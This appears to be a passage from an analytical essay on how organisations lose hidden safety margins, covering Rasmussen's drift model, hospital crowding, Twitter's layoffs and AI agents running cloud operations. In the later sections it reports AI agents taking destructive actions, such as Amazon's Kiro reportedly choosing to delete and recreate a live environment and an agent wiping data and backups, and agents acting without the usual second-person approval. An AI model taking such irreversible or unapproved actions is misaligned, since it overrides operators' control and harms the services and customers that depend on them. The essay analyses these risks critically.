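The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen modelled the combined effect of many such decisions in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure can't cover its costs. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, people can't or won't keep up. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe, and there may be an accident if the crossing can't be reversed.

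Work moves around constantly inside this space because people adapt their methods to the day's conditions. Rasmussen compares this movement to the random jostling of gas molecules, but two pressures give it a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move work closer to the safety boundary. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while people sustain it.

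People rarely notice the drift in a well-protected system. Designers of hazardous plants provide several defences, so when someone neglects one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one team can safely neglect a defence depends on which defences other teams have already given up, and the team usually can't see that. Rasmussen concludes that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to decay over time, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers an accident.

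One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure, the crew's working patterns and the ship's transfer to a port where it had to dock differently. People in separate departments and companies made these decisions, each trying to save money or time in their own area.

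Rasmussen does not discuss hidden slack, but his model suggests why losing it is dangerous. When a manager cuts a planned margin, the work moves closer to the boundary, and an engineer could in principle calculate by how much. Removing an unrecorded protection shifts the boundary itself towards the work, so the staff are closer to an accident even though they follow the same procedures at the same speed as before.

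The evidence for the model is mostly retrospective. Rasmussen cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant, all of which were disasters. Perrow's point about conditions A and B applies too, since nobody holds an inquiry into a plant that cut costs just as hard and had no accident. The model describes a plausible direction of movement, but not how fast an organisation moves or how far it is from an accident.

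Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise near it, rather than widen the margin. He expected people to adapt to wider margins and use them up, as drivers may do with better brakes. He thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. This is a good argument against adding slack indiscriminately. It is harder to apply when the boundary's position depends on unrecorded protections, such as an old copy or a helpful colleague, because someone has to find them before anyone can make the boundary visible.

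### Stretched systems and full hospitals

David Woods doubts that new technology relieves the pressure for long. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) describes his law of stretched systems, which says that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity" and that people use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo. He quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that equipment was designed to ease the operators' burden, but commanders used it to demand more from them.

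Suppose a team of four is fully busy and gets a tool that saves a quarter of its time. The team now has one person's worth of slack. If the company then removes one person, or gives all four a third more work, the team is as busy as before but now depends on the tool. When the tool fails, the team has a third more work than it can do.

Woods also thinks of boundaries a little differently from Rasmussen. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that he generalises an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it can fly safely. Every system can handle a certain range of demands, and bad things happen outside it. A stretched system already works near the edge of its range, so a smaller surprise can push it out.

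*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) gives a detailed example from hospitals. Its title is nuclear slang for what happens when a boiler fills completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, because the steam can compress. Once it goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly. A hospital goes solid when every unit is full. Until then, a patient who needs intensive care can wait in the recovery room, and a crisis in one unit doesn't spread to others.

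In a large American hospital, an operation on patient A was nearly over when the recovery room refused to take the patient because it was full. Patient B was in the recovery room, waiting for a bed in intensive care. Patient C was in that bed and was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but needed the bed of patient D, who was ready to leave and waiting for a relative to drive him home. D's wait for a ride was therefore holding up an operating theatre. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks, while senior managers tried to match each expected discharge with the end of an operation.

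Staff in a solid hospital have good reasons to create private reserves. Cook and Rasmussen describe how staff may exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses, or claim that a free bed is still being cleaned. A doctor may leave a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for another patient's operation. This hidden slack protects the unit that has it, but it also helps to keep the rest of the hospital full. An inventory of hidden slack would therefore include some that an organisation should want to remove.

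Going solid can also be profitable, because the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. If nothing goes wrong, people come to regard the tighter margin as normal. Cook and Rasmussen call this marginal creep, and note that only an accident shows for certain where the real boundary is. They make exceptions for commercial aviation and nuclear power, which are closely regulated and keep their accepted margins relatively fixed. So "every system" in Woods's law seems too strong, and it is better to treat the law as a tendency that firm rules can resist.

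### Why the last few percent matter most

A simple queue shows why a system can seem to work well for years and then deteriorate quickly. In this queue, one engineer handles requests in the order they arrive. She spends an average time S on each request, and her utilisation u is the fraction of her time that she is busy. T is the average time from a request's arrival to its completion, and N is the average number of requests waiting or in progress.

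A new request finds N others ahead of it on average, each needing another S, so T = S + NS. Requests arrive at a rate of u/S, and the number present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so N = uT/S. Substituting this gives T = S + uT, and therefore

T = S / (1 − u)

If a request takes half an hour of work and the engineer is busy 80% of the time, the average request takes two and a half hours to complete, including the wait. At 95%, it takes ten hours, although the arrival rate has risen only from 1.6 requests an hour to 1.9.

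The formula holds for random, independent arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, which vary widely. It also requires that nobody gives up waiting, that u stays below 1, and that the queue has had time to settle. If every request took exactly the same time, T would be 3S at 80% and 10.5S at 95%. If requests also arrived at perfectly regular intervals, nobody would wait, even at 99%, so spare time is useful because work is irregular.

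Sharing the work helps a great deal. The table compares one engineer with ten who take requests from a common queue, under the same assumptions.

| Utilisation | Average time with one engineer | Average time with ten engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2S | 1.0S |
| 80% | 5S | 1.2S |
| 90% | 10S | 1.7S |
| 95% | 20S | 2.7S |
| 99% | 100S | 10.6S |

A large team can therefore run at a utilisation that would cause severe delays in a small one, as long as its members can do one another's work. But if an outage sends a hundred urgent requests at once, the arrivals are no longer independent, and the delays will be much longer than those in the table.

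Studies of hospital deaths fit this picture only loosely. Cambridge Judge Business School (2014) describes an analysis of 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005 that found mortality rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5%. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding in their first week, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Tipping Point*. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2020) argue in *Stress on the Ward* that the tipping point comes when managers have run out of emergency measures and buffers, so that clinical staff must ration care and, under stress, make more errors.

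Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports a University of Basel study in which smaller hospitals reached their limit much earlier than large ones, as the table suggests they would. However, the queue formula gives a steepening curve with no tipping point. The researchers also did not assign patients to crowded wards at random, and hospitals may fill up in weeks when people are sicker in ways that discharge records don't capture.

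### Long outages in Puerto Rico and Australia

Hurricane Maria cut off electricity across Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. PREPA, the public utility, had filed for bankruptcy that July. By 6 November, the government had restored 42% of electricity, according to ENR's *Puerto Rico Grid Restoration Plagued by Historic Problems, New Challenges*. Nearly eight months after the storm, almost 25,000 homes and businesses, or 1.7% of customers, still had no power. EIA's *Puerto Rico electricity generation returned to pre-2017 hurricane levels one year later* shows that generation took nearly a year to approach its earlier level.

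PREPA had fallen behind on maintenance and lost workers before the storm. Brock Long, the head of the US emergency agency, told Congress that the government faced the results of "deferred maintenance and a system that was allowed to decay". Long's agency was being criticised for the slow repairs, so it had a motive to blame the utility. But a lineman with 20 years at PREPA gave a similar account in Bloomberg Law's *Puerto Rico Utility’s Shrinking Workforce Hinders Power Recovery* (2018). He said there were fewer crews because colleagues had retired early or taken better-paid jobs on the mainland. The island needed its own reserves more than most places because it had no neighbouring grid to borrow power from.

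The hurricane would have wrecked a well-kept grid too, so nobody can say how many of those months were due to the missing crews. An expert quoted by Good Morning America said only that poor maintenance "possibly magnified the damage". Puerto Rico is good evidence that depleted margins slow a recovery, but it gives little indication of how much.

On 18 September 2025, a botched firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus blocked emergency calls in several states for almost 14 hours. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 calls failed, and that Optus and its contractor Nokia took about 13 hours to realise there was a problem. The operations centre gave early alerts only cursory attention. The outage has been linked to two deaths.

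The repair itself took less than an hour. If the calls came at a steady rate, about 33 failed every hour, and following up an alert within the first hour would have reduced the number of failed calls from 455 to about 65. According to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*, an independent review found that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing critical work offshore. Outsourcing is not the same as cutting staff, and a fully staffed in-house team can also ignore alerts. Nearly all of the harm happened because Optus didn't pay enough attention to its alerts that day.

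### Twitter after the layoffs

Twitter is the best evidence that a company can lose most of its staff and keep operating. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and laid off about half the staff almost immediately. Many others left, and by March 2023 the workforce had fallen from about 7,500 to under 2,000, according to a report reposted by HITB.

Some observers expected Twitter to collapse quickly. ZDNET published *Why Twitter will fail shortly*, and a programmer told Fortune (2022) that "everything could break". Engineers there said it took six months to train someone for on-call work on some services. Other specialists were more cautious. Matthew Tejo, a reliability engineer who had left that August, had spent much of his time at Twitter automating its systems. He thought the site could keep running if nobody made major changes, though with weaker failsafes (ITPro, *Ex-Twitter tech lead says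 platform's infrastructure can sustain engineering layoffs*). Another reliability engineer, Ben Krueger, saw the biggest risk in "smaller things starting to degrade" (quoted in beSpacific, *Here's how a Twitter engineer says it will break*).

Tejo and Krueger were right. Hicks reports in *Twitter Performance in the Elon Era* that the monitoring company ThousandEyes recorded 208 incidents affecting Twitter's performance or availability between December 2022 and February 2023, compared with 100 in the same months a year earlier. Most were brief or affected a single function. Only one disruption in six months hit the whole service, for an hour on 6 March 2023. TechCentral reports that NetBlocks, which also tracks outages, used a different definition and counted six major ones in early 2023, compared with three in the same period of 2022. By either count, failures roughly doubled, but people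 could nearly always use the site.

Two of the larger failures began with a change somebody made, which fits Tejo's condition. On 8 February, users trying to post were told they had exceeded a daily limit. According to Fortune (2023), an engineer had accidentally deleted files for the service that sets the limits, and the team that would have fixed it had left. The outage on 6 March came from a faulty configuration change in a project to charge for access to Twitter's data. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reports that the project had only one reliability engineer. It also quotes an employee who blamed old, fragile code from before Musk's time. The layoffs therefore can't fully explain the doubling, especially as Musk was also demanding rapid product changes.

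Twitter's data centres allow a more precise distinction between protection and waste. In September 2022, before the takeover, extreme heat shut down all the equipment at the Sacramento site. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter’s data center knocked out by extreme heat in California* (2022) reports that the company said users noticed no disruption, but that a vice-president warned engineers that losing another site might leave Twitter unable to serve everyone. The three sites evidently backed one another up, at least for the main service.

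Musk had Sacramento closed for good on Christmas Eve. There was no immediate widespread outage, according to Data Center Dynamics, but a system for dealing with illegal and harmful content broke, and employees worked through the holiday to repair it and other faults. Musk later said he had been told that the sites were redundant, but not that Twitter's software contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. According to Futurism, Musk called the shutdown "a mistake", and his biographer Walter Isaacson writes that the service was unstable for two months. It is unclear why users had noticed nothing in September. Engineers may have worked around the references by hand for a short time, or the functions that failed may have been ones that users don't see.

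Even so, the closure may have been worth it. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company, now called X, puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. Twitter's 2021 revenue was about $5.1 billion, or $14 million a day. If lost revenue were the only cost of an outage, the savings would cover seven days of complete outage every year, far more than the site has had.

Slack is waste if removing it changes neither normal output nor the result of any plausible failure. Removing protective slack does not change normal output either, so nobody can tell it from waste in an ordinary week. Twitter's Sacramento data center was protective, but it probably cost the company more than the protection was worth to it. The operator of an emergency telephone network could not justify a similar cut by that comparison, because callers bear most of the harm from an outage and that harm does not appear in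 the operator's revenue.

Many of the people who left Twitter sold advertising or built new features, so they were never slack in its operations. An interviewee in Semafor estimated that a couple of hundred of the right people could keep the site running if they changed nothing. They could do so partly because engineers like Tejo had spent years automating the site's operations. By 2023 those engineers' salaries were no longer in the budget, but the company still used what they had built.

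### How long before a cut is safe?

Other executives soon drew conclusions. About two months after the takeover, *Musk's Server Cuts at Twitter Could Inspire Other CEOs*, by Woo and Holmes, described Twitter as a real-time experiment in how much server capacity a company could do without. The length of such an experiment should depend on how often the relevant failures occur.

For small faults, one winter was enough. If incidents are independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 17 between two quarters with 100 to 200 incidents each, and ThousandEyes found a difference of 108. Rare failures take much longer. If a failure happens λ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in t years is

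e^(−λt)

If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time t falls to 5% when λt is about 3. To be reasonably confident that a failure is rarer than once in 20 years, a company would have to go 60 years without one. Twitter has gone four years without collapsing, but at the same level of confidence that rules out only a collapse rate above about one every 16 months.

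X still has outages. One in January 2026 lasted about an hour and was the second that week, according to DW. CNA's *X recovers after outage affects thousands globally, Downdetector shows* (2026) describes another, on 22 June, which drew more than 25,000 reports from American users at its peak. Service was largely back the same day. Outage.Report's *Is X (former Twitter) down?* lists 66 incidents and about three days of downtime in the year to August 2026. But it relies on users' complaints, and sixteen complaints were enough to open an incident, so the true downtime was probably much shorter. It also has no figures from before 2022 for comparison.

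The calculation also treats the risk as constant, but risk seldom stays constant after a large cut. Unless someone maintains the automation that Tejo and his colleagues left behind, it fits the current software less well with every change. Meanwhile, the remaining engineers learn systems they didn't build, and may replace the most fragile ones. If the automation becomes outdated faster than the engineers learn, the quiet years just after a cut will make the cut look safer than it is.

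## What AI agents remove when they run operations

Twitter's engineers had automated much of their work before they left, using software that followed fixed instructions. An AI agent works out its own steps, so it can come across slack that nobody considered when setting it up. It could remove that slack in four ways. It can delete or rebuild something whose purpose nobody recorded. It can act before anyone has time to step in. It can use an operator's permissions to make a change that would normally need a second person's approval. And if agents do most of the work for long enough, people may lose the skill and knowledge they need to take over.

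Most reported incidents involving agents are ordinary errors, which don't necessarily remove slack. If an agent breaks a service and engineers restore it from a backup, they have used slack, but the backup is still there for the next failure. An agent has removed slack only if a later, unrelated failure would do more harm than before, for example because a copy no longer exists or nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. Few public cases clearly show this. The evidence is strongest for missing approvals. Researchers have measured skill loss, but in medicine rather than infrastructure, and their results conflict. Incidents involving deletion or speed show that agents can do damage but provide little evidence about hidden slack.

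### Deleting things whose purpose nobody recorded

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the summary of the newspaper's report in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

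Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also stresses that the event was small, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no inquiries from customers. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. It accepts that AI tools were involved but told reporters this was "a coincidence", so the two sides disagree mainly about what to blame.

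Deleting and recreating an environment is normal practice. Many cloud teams describe their servers in configuration files so that they can replace a faulty server instead of repairing it. This deliberately removes undocumented changes, which often cause faults. But the new environment contains only what the files describe, so it loses any manual fix that somebody made during an earlier outage and never wrote down. A copy like the payment company's is also lost if it was on one of the old disks.

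There seems to be no public case in which an agent deleted something that looked useless and people later discovered they had been depending on it. If the Financial Times is right, the Cost Explorer case shows that an agent with enough access may choose a destructive repair, but nobody has reported that the repair removed hidden slack. The PocketOS deletion comes closer because the agent's command also cut the company off from its backups, but those backups were planned.

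Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because the loss does no harm until something else fails, perhaps years later. By then nobody may remember that the deleted thing existed, and investigators would see only that recovery took a long time.

A careful agent could still make this mistake. Before deleting a file, it could search the logs for the last time a person or program opened it, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired engineer would. But hidden slack, like the engineer's old copy, usually looks unused.

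Agents may also delete more. Suppose an engineer deletes 50 unlabelled items a year, and one in 500 is the only good copy of something the company will need. The engineer destroys such a copy about once every ten years. An agent that deletes 1,000 items a year with the same care destroys two a year. If the agent is five times as careful, it still destroys one every two and a half years. These figures are invented, but they show why an agent with a lower error rate than a person could remove more slack.

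Amazon has also restricted deletion in the AWS DevOps Agent, which gained the ability to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) explains in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that the agent refuses to delete servers, storage buckets, database tables and similar resources, even if an operator approves. Operators have to delete them with their own credentials. This would prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS, though an operator could still delete the wrong thing on the agent's advice.

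### Leaving no time to step in

The payment company's colleague caught the mistake because the engineer's command was still on the screen. If colleagues happen to look at a screen g times an hour on average, at random moments, the chance that at least one of them looks during a period of t hours is

1 − e^(−gt)

If colleagues glance at an operator's screen six times an hour and the operator takes five minutes to prepare a command, the chance that someone looks during that time is 39%. If an agent prepares and runs the same command in ten seconds, the chance is less than 2%. Even that is probably too high, because an agent usually has no screen that a passing colleague could see. The agent may keep a complete log, but somebody has to decide to open it.

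An agent is faster than a person mostly because it can skip the pauses between steps. A person who hits an unexpected error often stops to think, complains aloud or asks someone, while an agent can go straight on to its next idea. The destructive command itself runs quickly whoever gives it. GitLab's engineer stopped the mistaken deletion almost at once and was still too late. By that standard, the nine seconds at PocketOS were not especially fast.

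In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in chemical plants and other process industries, with examples from aircraft. She argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If someone has to follow the details, the computer must work at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, even when these are less efficient. Bainbridge saw no role for people in responding to failures that develop within seconds. She thought such processes need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

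An agent that must wait for approval gives people as much time as they want, so speed removes slack mainly where agents act alone. An undo function also helps. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, describes STRATUS, a group of agents that can return a system to a safe state if a repair fails. But STRATUS's developers tested it on benchmarks, and a rollback can only restore what the system saved.

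Faster diagnosis also creates slack, because it leaves more time to contain the damage. The same review covers KRCA, an agent that cut the time needed to diagnose faults by 77.3% over six months of real use. At that rate, a diagnosis that used to take an hour would take less than 14 minutes. Another agent, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the root cause by 25.8%. In every such report, the operator had built the agent itself, and the review found no independent replication. These savings were at least measured, whereas there seems to be no comparable measurement of how often people used to stop a bad command in time, or how often they still can when an agent issues it.

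### Using an operator's permissions

The Cost Explorer incident is better evidence about approvals than about deletion. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. It wrote that the engineers in both cases did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior Amazon employee called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

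Amazon disputes much of this. It told the Financial Times that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected", which it considers a problem with user access, not AI autonomy. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting, and Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. On its website, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had also told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so perhaps something went wrong in an internal system.

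According to both accounts, Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. This is compatible with Amazon's claim of user error, though The Decoder sees some tension between them, because a second reader can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. If engineers normally needed a second person's approval before review was mandatory, that approval may have been partly a custom. It would then have been hidden slack, or close to it, and the agent would have got past it because nothing in the system enforced it. The public accounts are too short to confirm this.

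Amazon's comparison with a manual command also leaves out the engineer's restraint. People often have wider permissions than they need, which does little harm as long as they use few of them. An engineer who could delete an entire environment might hesitate or mention it to someone first, but an agent with the same permissions may not hesitate at the same point. In that case, the permissions had always been too broad, and an unrecorded habit had kept them from causing trouble. The token at PocketOS was a similar weakness.

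Even with a human approval step, fewer people may look at a change than before. When one engineer writes a change and another reviews it, two people have thought about it. AWS suggests having Kiro write a repair without any interaction, a developer review it, and an automated pipeline deploy it, which leaves the reviewer as the only person who has considered the change.

Amazon and Microsoft made different choices about permissions. The table compares their agents, using Takayama's description of Amazon's agent and Microsoft's documentation for its own.

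| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change to infrastructure | An operator, every time | An administrator in review mode, nobody in autonomous mode |
| Default when responding to incidents | Approval | Autonomous |
| Range of possible changes | A list that AWS maintains | Any action available through Azure's command line |
| Deleting resources | Refuses, even with approval | Can delete if it has permission |

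For each approved change, the AWS agent gets temporary credentials that cover only that operation, rather than inheriting all of its operator's access. The standard role that AWS supplies sets the upper limit, which is almost everything except managing identities and credentials. Takayama tested this by deliberately breaking a demonstration system. The agent correctly proposed restoring a firewall rule, which the role allowed, but could not do it because the operation was not on the agent's list of operations. In a second test, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the connection came back.

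Microsoft gives its agent more freedom. It tells customers, "If you can run it in az, your agent can run it too," where az is Azure's command-line program. If the agent lacks permission for an action, it asks for temporary access to act on a user's behalf, which lets it inherit that user's permissions directly. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that the agent would by default need explicit human approval to change Azure resources, but in the same announcement it advertised that the agent could resolve incidents autonomously by following a team's written procedures.

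Microsoft's guide to run modes still gives review as the default for the agent as a whole, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks now default to autonomous. Microsoft recommends review for incidents in production, but a team that creates a response plan and overlooks the setting could lose the approval step without deciding to. There are no public figures on how many teams have done this. The approval buttons also cover only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can, for example, send emails without approval.

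Microsoft advises new customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then make it autonomous for the kinds of action they consistently approve. This is reasonable for frequent, harmless actions, but four weeks is a short time in which to catch rare mistakes. Suppose a team sees 20 proposed restarts in that time and rightly approves them all. Even if 14% of the agent's proposals were harmful, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 20 good ones in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team may also have approved a few without reading them closely, which would make the record even weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

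On current evidence, agents can make changes that no second person has approved, and one widely sold product makes this the default for some work. It is less clear how much protection this removes, because that depends on how well the approvals caught errors. The hospital studies give little reason to assume that a mandatory second signature was stopping many of them.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

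Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their account information for six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats reports of 6.3 million lost orders that day and 120,000 in an outage on 2 March.

The dispute over AI's role began with an internal Amazon document. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw a version that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one, and public evidence doesn't show which. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that Dave Treadwell,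 the senior vice-president responsible for the website's infrastructure, acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

In a correction on its website, Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages. It accepts that one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon regards this as the engineer's error but says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

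Old internal wiki pages are common, and experienced staff often know which ones to ignore. If the engineer had asked a colleague instead of the tool, the colleague might have warned that the page was out of date. That knowledge would have been hidden slack, a protection that no document recorded. But this is a guess about what a colleague would have known, and the engineer might equally have read the old page directly and made the same mistake.

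None of the accounts identifies a protection that disappeared after Amazon introduced AI tools. AI-assisted coding may have increased the number of changes, leaving reviewers less time for each one, but Amazon has not published the figures needed to confirm this. The outages are therefore at most evidence that AI tools contributed to errors, and Amazon concedes only one such error.

Amazon's response is clearer, and it added slack. Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems, in which engineers had to obtain extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra approvals applied to every critical change, whether or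 not the engineer had used AI. Amazon also had more documented protection after the Cost Explorer incident than before it. Visible failures tend to lead to added protection, but when a protection disappears without causing an outage, nobody has a reason to replace it.

### Losing the skill to take over

The ironies in Bainbridge's title follow from a common approach to automation. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest and rarest. Better automation also gives operators less practice, yet they must take over when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge argues that an operator who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but probably won't be.

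When agents run operations, several kinds of human knowledge fade or never form. Experienced plant operators could bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot in both directions. An expert who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a problem comes from the process or from the last adjustment. People also remember facts about a system better if they use them often. Operators need time to build a picture of what the system is currently doing, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. If an agent wakes an engineer at three in the morning after its repairs have failed, the engineer starts without that picture and also has to find out what the agent changed.

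Having people monitor the automation doesn't solve the problem. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and people who must write down readings can do so without noticing what the numbers are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

In 1983, people were already concerned that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This slack is hidden and temporary, because a company hires these people to watch the automation, and their ability to work without it comes from an earlier job. By 2019, Norsk Hydro had lost this slack on some of its machines.

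Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Neither can prepare people for a fault that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training, though a manager looking for savings is likely to conclude that they need the least. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there, which gave them practice the company had not planned.

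*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument with examples but few measurements. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The review relied on published and reported cases, so it could not show how widespread the ironies were.

Some of the best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that tested whether doctors who had used such a tool became worse at working without it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without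 AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

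But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained, and it is unclear exactly how patients ended up in the later group. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It was also too small to show whether most of the 19 doctors got worse or only a few. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Doctors might have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the tool, since another study found that people's eyes move around less when AI marks the image.

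*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not clearly different from the start after adjustment for differences between patients.

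The two results may be compatible. The odds ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one, although the studies counted different things. The tool had not helped these Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

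Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for operations, because when an agent fails during an outage, people who relied on it the day before have to take over within minutes. They are more like the Polish doctors, although the Norwegian study had the stronger design.

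Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with an AI tool later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but this retrospective study covered only six doctors.

All of this evidence concerns a tool that points things out while a doctor does the work. An operations agent can do the whole diagnosis and sometimes the repair, which leaves people much less practice, so their skills might decline further. But engineers can rehearse on a copy of a system and read the agent's log, and they may also keep working on incidents alongside the agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2026) describes such an arrangement at AWS, where staff and an agent handled 232 production incidents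 in 17 weeks. They worked from runbooks, the written steps for diagnosing and repairing known faults, and improving these also records some undocumented knowledge. No public study seems to have measured how well on-call engineers restore a system without help before and after they start using agents.

### Staff cuts and other industries

If a company lets operations staff go because agents do their work, it immediately loses their skills and spare attention. Several companies have linked large layoffs to AI, but the announcements rarely show what work the departing employees did. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly in middle management, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg notes that a memo announcing the October layoffs cited "transformative technology", while Amazon's chief executive attributed them to culture. Neither explanation shows that the people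 who left ran live systems, so this evidence doesn't link the layoffs to the March outages.

The payments company Block cut about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026 and said AI made the cuts possible. There is no public count of how many worked in operations. The software company Salesforce is a closer match to the support cases at Railway, because it cut 4,000 support jobs and its chief executive said he needed fewer people. But nobody has shown that Salesforce's customers now get less help with unusual requests.

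The remaining staff may not have more time to notice things. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the monitoring company ActivTrak, which found that after people adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled and their focused, uninterrupted time fell by 9%. This fits Woods's law of stretched systems. However, the workers were not specifically operations staff, and they may have adopted AI because they were getting busier.

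Nearly all the public evidence about what agents may do without supervision comes from cloud computing. Electricity grids, telephone networks and transport seem to have no comparable public rules on which live changes an AI agent may make alone, and no published figures linking agents to cuts in control-room or repair staff. The long outages in Puerto Rico and at Optus are not known to have involved AI agents.

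## Whether AI agents can replace the slack they remove

The payment company's backups were unreadable for eight months before anyone needed them. An agent that restored the latest backup every night and compared it with the live database would have exposed the fault the morning after it began. At GitLab, the same routine would have revealed that the daily dumps were missing. Both companies could then have recovered without relying on a copy that happened to exist.

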